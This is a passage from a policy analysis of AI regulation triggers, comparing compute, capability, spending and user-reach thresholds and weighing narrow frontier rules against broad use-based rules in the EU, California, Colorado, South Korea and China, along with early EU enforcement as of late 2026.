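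GPT-5 is a better test because it used less pre-training than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, whereas a company's newer models usually use more. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-5 resembles the first of two ways Erben and colleagues thought compute thresholds could fail, in which developers improve an existing or smaller base model through later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. It isn't clear that GPT-5 is a full example, since reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute and the EU counts it.

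In 2026, compute is still a reasonable way to guess which companies are near the frontier, but it is a bad way to rank two models of similar size, and it does not measure danger. Heim and Koessler called it an imperfect proxy for risk and claimed only that it works as a first filter. Legislatures that attach all the duties to the compute figure, without a further review that could exempt models above it or add models below it, rely on it more than its supporters proposed.

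### Small models and the SB 1047 veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. He warned that a law about the largest models might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and how sensitive the decisions involved were.

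Supporters of a size test can reasonably argue that new dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in the largest and most expensive general-purpose models, so a government can study those to learn what smaller ones will soon be able to do. The open-weight figures support this, with a lag of three to seven months. But once a small model catches up, SB 53 imposes no duties on its developer, even if everyone now knows that the ability is dangerous.

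The veto argument is strongest for specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU figure and a hundredth of California's. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway, because a model needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 51. But only a general-purpose model can enter the top tier, and the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models includes whether they generate text, speech, images or video. A company that sold a protein model would have a good argument that the rules had never applied to it.

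Executive Order 14110 addressed this problem with a separate threshold for biological models, which ESM3 exceeds about tenfold. The state laws omitted that threshold, so their drafters could have fixed part of the fault Newsom found by adding a sentence. A separate threshold for biological models would cover few companies and would answer the veto argument better than a lower general threshold, which would cover hundreds of chatbots to reach a handful of biology tools.

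### Other possible triggers

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. It might, for example, cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would capture a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP keeps rising. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch's mid-2025 list have estimated training compute at or above that level.

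This would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but companies would find it hard to plan around, because a developer could start training below the line and finish above it, or the reverse. Erben and colleagues also worry that a leading laboratory could move the line by choosing what to disclose. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest run, publishing it also reveals how much compute the leader used. Fixing the threshold for a few months at a time, using figures that developers report in confidence, would make planning easier but would still reveal the leader's compute. Indexing the threshold to the long-run growth trend avoids this disclosure but risks setting the threshold too high. The trend figure for December 2026, 9 × 10^26, is above every run that outsiders know of.

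Testing capability directly would be the obvious choice if the tests were good. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for benchmarks and indicators to supplement the compute figure. A capability test covers an efficient small model and excludes a large mediocre one. But it needs a finished model, and the result depends heavily on the test. In November 2026, Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A developer near a legal threshold would argue for whichever test placed its model below it.

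In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that lawmakers regulate frontier developers as companies, rather than regulate individual models, and use a trigger such as spending on AI research and development. This suits a developer with dozens of models, some never released, and makes it pointless to split a training run to stay under a compute threshold. Accountants can check spending more easily than outsiders can check FLOP. A spending test also identifies large developers better than California's revenue test, which treats a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little as a small company.

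A spending threshold misses companies that follow the leaders cheaply, however, and it goes out of date like any other threshold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, by Epoch's estimate, and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by late 2026. A $1 billion threshold would have missed the company in 2023, when it was already one of the leaders.

The number of users measures a model's reach. Even a mediocre model with a hundred million users can spread a bias or an error very widely, which is the kind of risk that the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* addresses. Reach is close to useless as a criterion for weapons and cyberattacks, since one user is enough to cause the harm. A new model also has no users on the day of its release, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download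 and run themselves.

An authority can designate a model in any of these cases, but only after officials have noticed it and prepared a justification that will survive a challenge. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, which is enough to act on an alert about one unusual model but not to search the market for such models.

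The table applies each trigger to four cases. The start-up's model is hypothetical. It is distilled, nearly as capable as the leading models, and made by a company that spends little.

| Trigger | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) | GPT-4, from 2023 (2.1 × 10^25) | Start-up's distilled model (5 × 10^24) | ESM3 (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed, 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
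| Within a factor of ten of the largest known run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capability close to the leaders | At release, yes; by now probably not | No | Yes | Only if the tests include biology |
| Developer's research spending | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Number of users | Probably | While it was popular | Only if it becomes popular | No |
| Designation | Possible | Hard to justify now | Possible | Only if it counts as general-purpose |

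Changing the compute figure makes no difference to the last two columns unless the new figure is much lower. A legislature that cares about them needs a second trigger, and capability tests combined with designation seem to be the best available option. It can then use compute or spending for the simpler task of identifying large developers in advance. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the desired policy outcome for much the same reason. A crude test is good enough for a disclosure rule, because a company covered by mistake faces little burden.

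### The dispute over the EU's 10^25

Before the duties began, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August 2025. It made the request in a document dated 20 January 2025, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany both wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. France might care because of Mistral's models. Epoch's list puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both.

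Safety experts also wanted a change. Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption it creates. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, he and the other chairs of the Code's safety chapter said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They feared that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to use some mix of a new threshold, a fast procedure for contesting the presumption, capability-based tests, and published enforcement priorities.

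Erben and colleagues made the most specific recommendation, a threshold of 10^26 with reviews twice a year, so that the rules would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only two models on Epoch's list had estimates above 10^26 in mid-2025, although some of the eight without estimates may also have been above it. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, 24 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2026. The threshold would therefore have been too high for the stated aim when the study came out and too low about a year later, which supports the regular reviews more than the figure itself. The study's own forecast of the number of models above 10^25 was so uncertain that it ranged from 25 to 2,007 across the dates it considered.

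The warnings about numbers also involve a confusion between models and companies. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only twelve developers, which is within the range the chairs had in mind, and some of those developers may not supply the EU. A developer writes one safety framework for all its models, so the workload grows more slowly than the number of models, but each additional model still needs its own report, which someone has to write and someone else has to read.

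There are good reasons to hesitate before raising the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is probably much more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and under a threshold of 10^26 its developer would not have to notify anyone. The Commission would have to find the model on its own before it could designate it. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for the less risky models instead of dropping them. That seems the better course for the EU. It could keep the notification threshold at 10^25, since notifying is a very small burden for a developer, and decide rebuttals quickly so that models that trail the leaders are released from further duties. A company would then have to show that its model is behind, and the Commission would still know that the model exists.

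Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary, but the Commission has a lot of room to decide when that is, with no formula or deadline. It can also add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, and it can publish enforcement priorities or speed up rebuttals without one.

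The Commission has nonetheless moved slowly. It planned to brief member states on its intentions in September 2025. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), it still had not committed to an update in April 2026, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold. Legislators had an obvious chance to change the figure in the Digital Omnibus that July but did not. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable. The Commission's power to fine the models' developers began on 2 August 2026, and as of early December there is no sign of a delegated act.

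### Changing the number in South Korea and California

South Korea's government can change its compute threshold without asking the National Assembly, because the figure is in the enforcement decree rather than the act. The two extra conditions are also in the decree, so the government can narrow the rule without raising the threshold. Replacing compute with another measure would probably require amending the act, so the working group's review of the compute test could end up before the National Assembly.

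In California, only the legislature can change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes. A change to California's law would not apply in New York or Illinois, which set the thresholds in their own statutes.

Developers can plan for changes to California's threshold because a bill takes months to pass and the process is public. Erben and colleagues estimate that a large training run takes two to six months, so a sudden change in the threshold could catch a company halfway through one. They suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, which would give developers similar notice under a faster procedure. The drawback of California's approach is that an obsolete threshold can survive for years because no legislator has a reason to reopen the bill.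 Yet the EU's experience suggests that the legal power to act quickly is not enough to keep a threshold current, since the Commission has had that power all along and has not changed the EU's threshold.

California's Department of Technology must complete its first review of the threshold by 1 January 2027. It will have to assess whether 10^26 operations still identifies frontier models, although most frontier developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training. SB 53 does not clearly give the department a way to demand those figures.

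## Choosing between narrow and broad rules

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves most AI models and products with few duties or none. Legislators who set one assume that the worst risks come from the models above it, and that other laws can deal with harm from AI below it. The first assumption seems reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks. The second is weaker, partly because some of those other laws do not apply yet.

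### The case for narrow rules

Dangerous abilities, such as expert help with a pathogen, have tended to appear first in the most expensive models, which few companies train. A government that examined the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would probably have seen most new abilities before they spread.

Developers are also well placed to act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee generic misuse such as writing malware. A hospital that buys a product built on the model has little control over the data or those safeguards. But Teichmann applies the same principles to the hospital, which controls who uses the product and whether a person checks its output. The principles therefore support giving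 developers duties for risks that come from the model itself, but they don't support exempting everyone else.

Much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size, so it weighs more heavily on small companies. If a developer needs 15 specialists at $300,000 a year each to write a safety framework, test its models and file reports, it spends $4.5 million a year. That is 0.9% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million line and 45% for one with revenue of $10 million. The EU's threshold fits this reasoning less well because it is based on training compute, not revenue. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, so the same team would cost roughly 40% of that amount each year.

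A high threshold also spares most volunteer projects without anyone having to define "open source". The EU needs a definition because it exempts open-source models from some paperwork, and Teichmann notes that it is still unclear how open a model has to be to qualify. An exemption that is too generous lets powerful models escape the rules, while one that is too strict discourages useful releases.

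Finally, a small regulator can get to know a dozen companies. The Commission's 36-person evaluation unit has three staff for each developer on Epoch's list. A unit of that size could not follow every employer in Europe that uses software to screen applicants. In notes on AI definitions for the policy group Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues say every regulator faces a dilemma between dealing with most of the foreseeable risks and spending far more to reach the long tail of remaining risks.

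### What compliance costs

Much of this case rests on cost, and the evidence on cost is poor. In 2021, the European Commission estimated the cost of complying with the EU's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and lending. For an average system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission drew on a supporting study that added up the staff time for each requirement, years before anyone had written the technical standards that would determine how much work was needed.

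Those standards were then delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, acknowledges in its recitals that the delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", though the recitals do not quantify it.

An industry estimate is much larger. 심 reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* that an Amazon Web Services policy official told a Korean conference that European companies spend about 40% of their technology budgets on regulatory compliance. The official cited research by the consultancy Strand Partners, which also found that more than two-thirds of companies were unsure which duties applied to them, and that those facing such uncertainty tended to cut planned AI investment by about 20%.

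The 40% figure is nearly useless for choosing between narrow and broad AI rules. It covers compliance with all regulation, presumably including data protection and cybersecurity. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties had also not yet begun, and Amazon has an interest in lighter regulation. The finding about uncertainty is more relevant because it suggests that unclear scope burdens even companies that turn out not to be covered. A numerical threshold makes it clearer which companies are covered.

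Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost. The complaint is fair, but without that analysis nobody can say with much confidence that the rules cost too much. Cost figures for the frontier statutes are also hard to find, which is why the 15 specialists above are hypothetical.

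### The case for broader rules

Much of the harm AI has already caused did not require a frontier model. Older and smaller image models can make fake nude pictures of real people, and a modest language model can write a convincing fraudulent email. Lenhart and colleagues add that misinformation, bias and privacy violations can arise from general-purpose models regardless of their training compute. They also worry that developers will design models to stay below the compute threshold instead of making them safer.

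Ordinary mistakes can add up, particularly when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose five employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools make mistakes independently, a qualified applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If the tools all run on one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 1 in 10. Real tools fall between these two cases. Each rejection would look ordinary, and even together they would fall far short of California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

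*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists this kind of dependence as one of four ways AI can cause systemic harm. Another is that several similar models fail together, as when trading systems all sell at once. A third is that a model becomes part of a large platform that spreads its output. The paper's example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent at scale on X. The last is that an institution builds a model into its decisions, as when a police force decides where to patrol using predictions that reproduce old biases.

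In three of the four, the danger lies mainly in how models are connected to each other or to institutions. "Systemic risk" had this meaning in finance, where it describes failures that spread from one bank to others until the whole system is in trouble. A regulator who examined only the largest bank's capabilities would miss most of that risk.

Legal definitions also affect which risks companies look for. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess, and Hacker and colleagues observe that fundamental rights barely appear among them. Developers are supposed to consider discrimination when they search for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will reliably happen. They are probably right, because a safety team with a release date will test the listed risks first, and outside evaluators will build the tests that developers ask for.

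### Which models can pose systemic risk, and which ones the Act regulates

Hacker and colleagues trace the problem to the wording of the AI Act. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Since the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, only a leading model can pose systemic risk in the legal sense.

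How much this excludes depends on the word "specific", which they think could mean one of three things:

- The whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or produce biased answers.
- The level of risk, meaning its probability combined with its severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if those models help an attacker much more than older ones do.
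- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. This would cover false statements and large-scale discrimination.

They prefer the third reading but conclude that the second is the law, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, and the Commission assumes the same in its guidelines. So a serious risk does not count if it is about as serious in older models.

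False statements, or hallucinations, are a difficult case because newer models may make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Chelli and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Both models are long out of date, but the direction matters more here than the exact rates. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk is not specific to them, however many people rely on their answers. The only counterargument is that a better model's errors are more persuasive and so do more damage. Hacker and colleagues also review evidence on discrimination, which is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to have grown with size in the Llama and GPT families.

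Under this definition, an older model can also stop being classed as posing systemic risk when better models appear, even if the same people keep using it in the same way.

Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by the harm and how it spreads, whatever the model. A separate provision would list which models carry the duties in Article 55, based on compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. They accept that legislators may have good reasons to keep that list short, such as sparing small companies, making the rule clear or concentrating enforcement. But they object to a text that implies that models left off the list cannot cause systemic harm.

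This argument is convincing, and it is compatible with narrow rules. The change would mainly affect what covered developers have to look for. The developer of a leading model would have to assess discrimination even if its model were no worse in this respect than those of 2023, while a small developer would still have no duty under Article 55. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but those companies must assess a wide range of harms, including discrimination and effects on elections.

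Their own definition, though, is so broad that it would not help a regulator decide where to start. They conclude that discrimination at scale, hallucinations and AI's environmental effects all qualify as systemic risks, so by their definition nearly every popular model poses one.

They also argue that a very capable model should be in the top tier only if it presents systemic risk, so one with near-perfect safeguards might stay out. The Commission takes the opposite view of safeguards, which makes more sense because a developer whose safeguards took it out of the tier would also lose the legal duty to maintain them.

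### Do other laws cover the rest?

Defenders of narrow rules usually reply that other laws already deal with discrimination, fraud and manipulation. The table shows whether this is true for four harms in the EU, assuming the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

| Harm | Other law that applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Anti-discrimination and data protection law; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Until then, the AI Act's duty to manage the tool's risks |
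| False statements by a chatbot | Digital Services Act, if the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine | Most stand-alone chatbots used for general purposes |
| Fake nude images of real people | A ban added by the Digital Omnibus | Little on paper, but enforcement is hard once people can run a model themselves |
| Fraudulent messages | Criminal law, against the fraudster | Any general duty on the model's developer to make fraud harder |

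The reply works best for the images. The ban prohibits companies from supplying an AI system intended to make such material, or a general image tool that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without reasonable safeguards. The ban has no model-size test, so it applies to apps from small and large companies alike. But the European Union adopted it only after "nudification" apps had proliferated, and a legislature that relies on a specific law for each harm will usually act after the harm has spread.

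The reply is half right about the hiring tool. Employers may not discriminate, whatever software they use. But a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked the applications has little reason to suspect that it discriminated, and one person's rejection cannot reveal a statistical pattern. This year Colorado's legislators dropped a separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination but kept a duty to tell people when software influences a decision about them. Mondaq's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* points out that companies can still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law. Telling people about the software makes it easier for them to use that law.

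Other laws may also put the burden on the wrong party. Lenhart and colleagues cite an example from Boine and Rolnick (2025) in which a teacher uses a general chatbot to grade students. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the teacher or the school might legally become the provider of a high-risk system and have to produce all the required documentation. The developer knows far more about the chatbot but cannot foresee every use.

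### How four broad regimes have fared

**The EU's high-risk rules** were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In the recitals, legislators mainly justified the delay by saying that the technical standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were behind schedule, and that keeping the original date would significantly raise companies' costs.

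The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally stay there without meeting the requirements unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. The extra sixteen months therefore give companies more time to prepare, but also to sell systems that may never have to comply.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. One likely reason is that the drafters of the Code of Practice had to write for a handful of developers, while the high-risk standards have to work for medical devices, exam grading and credit scoring.

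**China** regulates public-facing AI services without a compute threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes three sets of rules. Since 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Synthetic media rules from 2023 require labels and verification of users' real names. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, also from 2023, require a security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes".

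That last phrase is a materiality test based on political influence. Levy and Perl conclude that risk classification in China depends mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and much less on harm to individual rights. A small public chatbot could meet the test, while a far more capable model used only inside a company might not. The Chinese rules show that a government can apply duties to public AI services quickly and without a size threshold. They are much weaker evidence that a democracy could do the same, since China's regulator does not face the courts, lobbies and elections that slowed the other regimes. The Chinese rules also do not show that broad rules reduce discrimination, which was not their main purpose.

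South Korea's rules for high-impact AI, in fields such as energy and health care, have applied since January 2026, although the ministry is holding back on most fines. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that after six months companies were still worried about the criteria for high-impact AI. Legislators have proposed both broader and narrower rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns and manages workers, and another would let the state designate individual models as dangerous to national security or public safety.

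Colorado has changed course most sharply. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems every year. It never took effect. The legislature postponed it, and xAI sued in April 2026 with support from the US Justice Department. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It had passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Luitel 2026, *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules*).

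The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care, education or a public benefit. A company that uses such software must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. On request, it must also explain how to correct inaccurate data and offer a review by a trained person who can change the result, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

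Software meets Colorado's materiality test if it "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the output could have altered the outcome. The new test is hard to apply when a person reviews the case independently and reaches the same answer as the software. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses were still arguing about this in October. A compute threshold is crude, but applying it doesn't require working out what influenced a loan officer's decision.

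Colorado's law exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for the decisions it covers and their terms of use forbid that use. The EU Council's 2022 text was similar, in that a developer could have avoided duties by prohibiting high-risk uses. Colorado's exception weakens the law less because the law mainly regulates the company making the decision, and an employer that deliberately uses a chatbot to rank applicants would struggle to rely on the exception.

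Colorado's new law is narrower than its old one in most respects, but it has no exemption for small businesses (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation.

As of early December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state adopted detailed rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, and they become final 20 days after publication. xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If that period began on 19 November, it ends on 17 December. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Luitel adds that the order also protects companies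 from enforcement over violations during the freeze, so a company that ignores the law in January may never face a state penalty for it.

### What the delays and revisions show

The EU and Colorado both found that a broad law needs a lot of supporting work before companies can follow it. Someone has to write standards for each field, appoint authorities and settle what an adequate notice looks like. A law that covers banks, landlords and hospitals also gives all of them a reason to lobby. A legislature considering a broad law should plan for these disadvantages and have the standards ready before it sets a start date.

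The delays provide very little evidence about whether the duties would have worked. Colorado's 2024 law and most of the EU's high-risk requirements have never applied, so nobody has measured what they would have cost or prevented. Postponing the duties did not reduce the harms they were meant to address. Colorado legislators agreed almost unanimously on notice and human review, but they voted while a lawsuit was under way and an unpopular law was about to take effect.

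Narrow bills have also been vetoed or weakened. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 lost its audit requirement, and New York removed its ban on risky releases. Among both narrow and broad laws, the duties that survived were mostly about disclosure. American legislators in particular may accept disclosure but resist anything stronger, however many companies a law covers.

### Combining the two

Most jurisdictions with narrow rules also have some broad ones. The EU combines light duties for every general-purpose model, heavy duties for the top tier, separate rules for high-risk uses, and outright bans. In California, SB 53 is narrow, but the state's privacy regulator has also written broader rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that the regulator's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy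 act, so many systems will fall outside them. They also exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, whereas Colorado's law has no such general exclusion.

The light duties in a mixed design exist mainly to pass on information. A company that builds a hiring product on someone else's model has to assess the product's risks, and Teichmann notes that this depends heavily on how complete the model developer's documentation is. A small developer can write down what its model was trained on and where it performs badly without hiring a safety team, so requiring this of every developer costs little, and it makes the rules on uses workable. It would cost far more to have every developer test whether its model could help with biological weapons, and for most small models the tests would find nothing.

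Mixed designs create overlaps. A chatbot inside a large social network is subject to both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues warn that separate assessments can miss harm that comes from combining the model with the platform, such as when a recommendation algorithm spreads a model's biased answers to millions of people. The Digital Omnibus addresses part of this problem by making the Commission responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms. The platform's existing risk assessment comes first, so the arrangement will work only if that assessment also covers the model.

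The balance between narrow and broad rules should depend partly on whether a risk grows with capability. If it does, as with cyberattacks, rules for the leading models will catch it early. If the risk stays level or falls as models improve, as hallucinations seem to, a size threshold selects the wrong models, and the rule should depend on how people use models instead.

The choice also depends on how quickly smaller developers catch up. A narrow rule may be enough when an ability stays with the leading developers for years. The gap is now somewhere between three and seven months, so a narrow rule gives the government a warning, and the government needs another measure ready for when the ability spreads. That measure might be a duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA instead of one on every model developer.

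Existing law is most likely to need supplementing where victims can't find out what happened. People usually notice when a fraudster has emptied their bank account, so better policing may do more than a new AI law. But applicants are unaware when a tool ranks them below someone equally qualified, so a broad duty to notify them is worth having even if a legislature rejects the rest of Colorado's law.

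The choice also depends on enforcement capacity. Financial and health regulators that already inspect companies using AI can take on use-based rules with some extra training. A government without such regulators would have nobody to enforce a broad law, so it should probably start with the few developers that a small team can monitor.

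## Checking whether the rules work in practice

All of these regimes depend heavily on companies reporting on themselves, so even a well-drafted rule can fail. An outside observer can check four things: whether developers above the threshold identify themselves, whether their filings include information that isn't already public, whether they report incidents to the authority on time, and whether the authority acts when something goes wrong. Passing these checks would not prove that a rule has made models safer, because prevented disasters can't be counted. But a regime that fails all four probably prevents little harm.

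There is little evidence yet on whether the rules work. The EU's enforcement powers are four months old, California's law is in its first year, South Korea is holding back on fines, and the New York and Illinois statutes do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### Powers and penalties

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after most of the duties began. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq reports that the same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information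 or gives a misleading answer.

The Commission's "first tool of choice" is a technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange in which officials question a developer about its practices. It keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

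Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article by Min on the draft decree, puts South Korea's maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $22,500. Min's examples of violations are failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI and, for some foreign companies, failing to appoint a local representative. Neither breaches the safety duty in Article 32, so it is unclear whether breaching that article leads directly to a fine.

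For the developer in the earlier examples with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum fine is about $60 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and $22,500 in South Korea. If its revenue were $200 million, the EU maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of revenue would be only $6 million, and California could not fine it under SB 53.

### Whether developers identify themselves

Developers notify the Commission in private. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a list or of any model the Commission has designated. Outsiders therefore can't check whether every developer that should have notified the Commission has done so. The leading companies probably have, since the Commission writes that most relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and that the AI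 Office has been receiving information from them. Publishing the list would be an easy way to let others check.

The evidence is better on the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model, and it is not encouraging. In March 2026 a Commission official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026). By late August, Mondaq reports, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues with the regulator. Some may have broken no rule, because older models have until August 2027 to comply, but these companies have done little to identify themselves.

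### The first EU information requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on the 24th. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) dates that post to the last weekend of August and the Commission's announcement to 1 September.

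One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other covered copyright and training data and went to the companies that had not published summaries. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Sources disagree on whether "more than 30" refers to all the companies or only those asked about copyright, so the figure doesn't show how many developers the Commission asked about safety.

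The Commission sent formal requests within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so, which is quick by its standards. But the requests are only a preliminary step, and it has announced no findings. Several companies have replied, according to the AFP report *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, published by Boursorama, but the Commission would not name them.

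The power to evaluate models may be harder to use. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments, and there is no public sign that it has carried out a formal evaluation yet. AFP reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An official expected this to happen again.

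Staff numbers also limit what the AI Office can do. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the 2027 budget. The campaign group SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, as the threshold was meant to allow, but some of the same staff are also needed to pursue 30 missing training-data summaries.

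Outsiders have few ways to report problems. According to Help Net Security, the public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Insiders and companies that build products on a model have separate channels, but there is none for someone whose computers a model has attacked.

### The Hugging Face break-in

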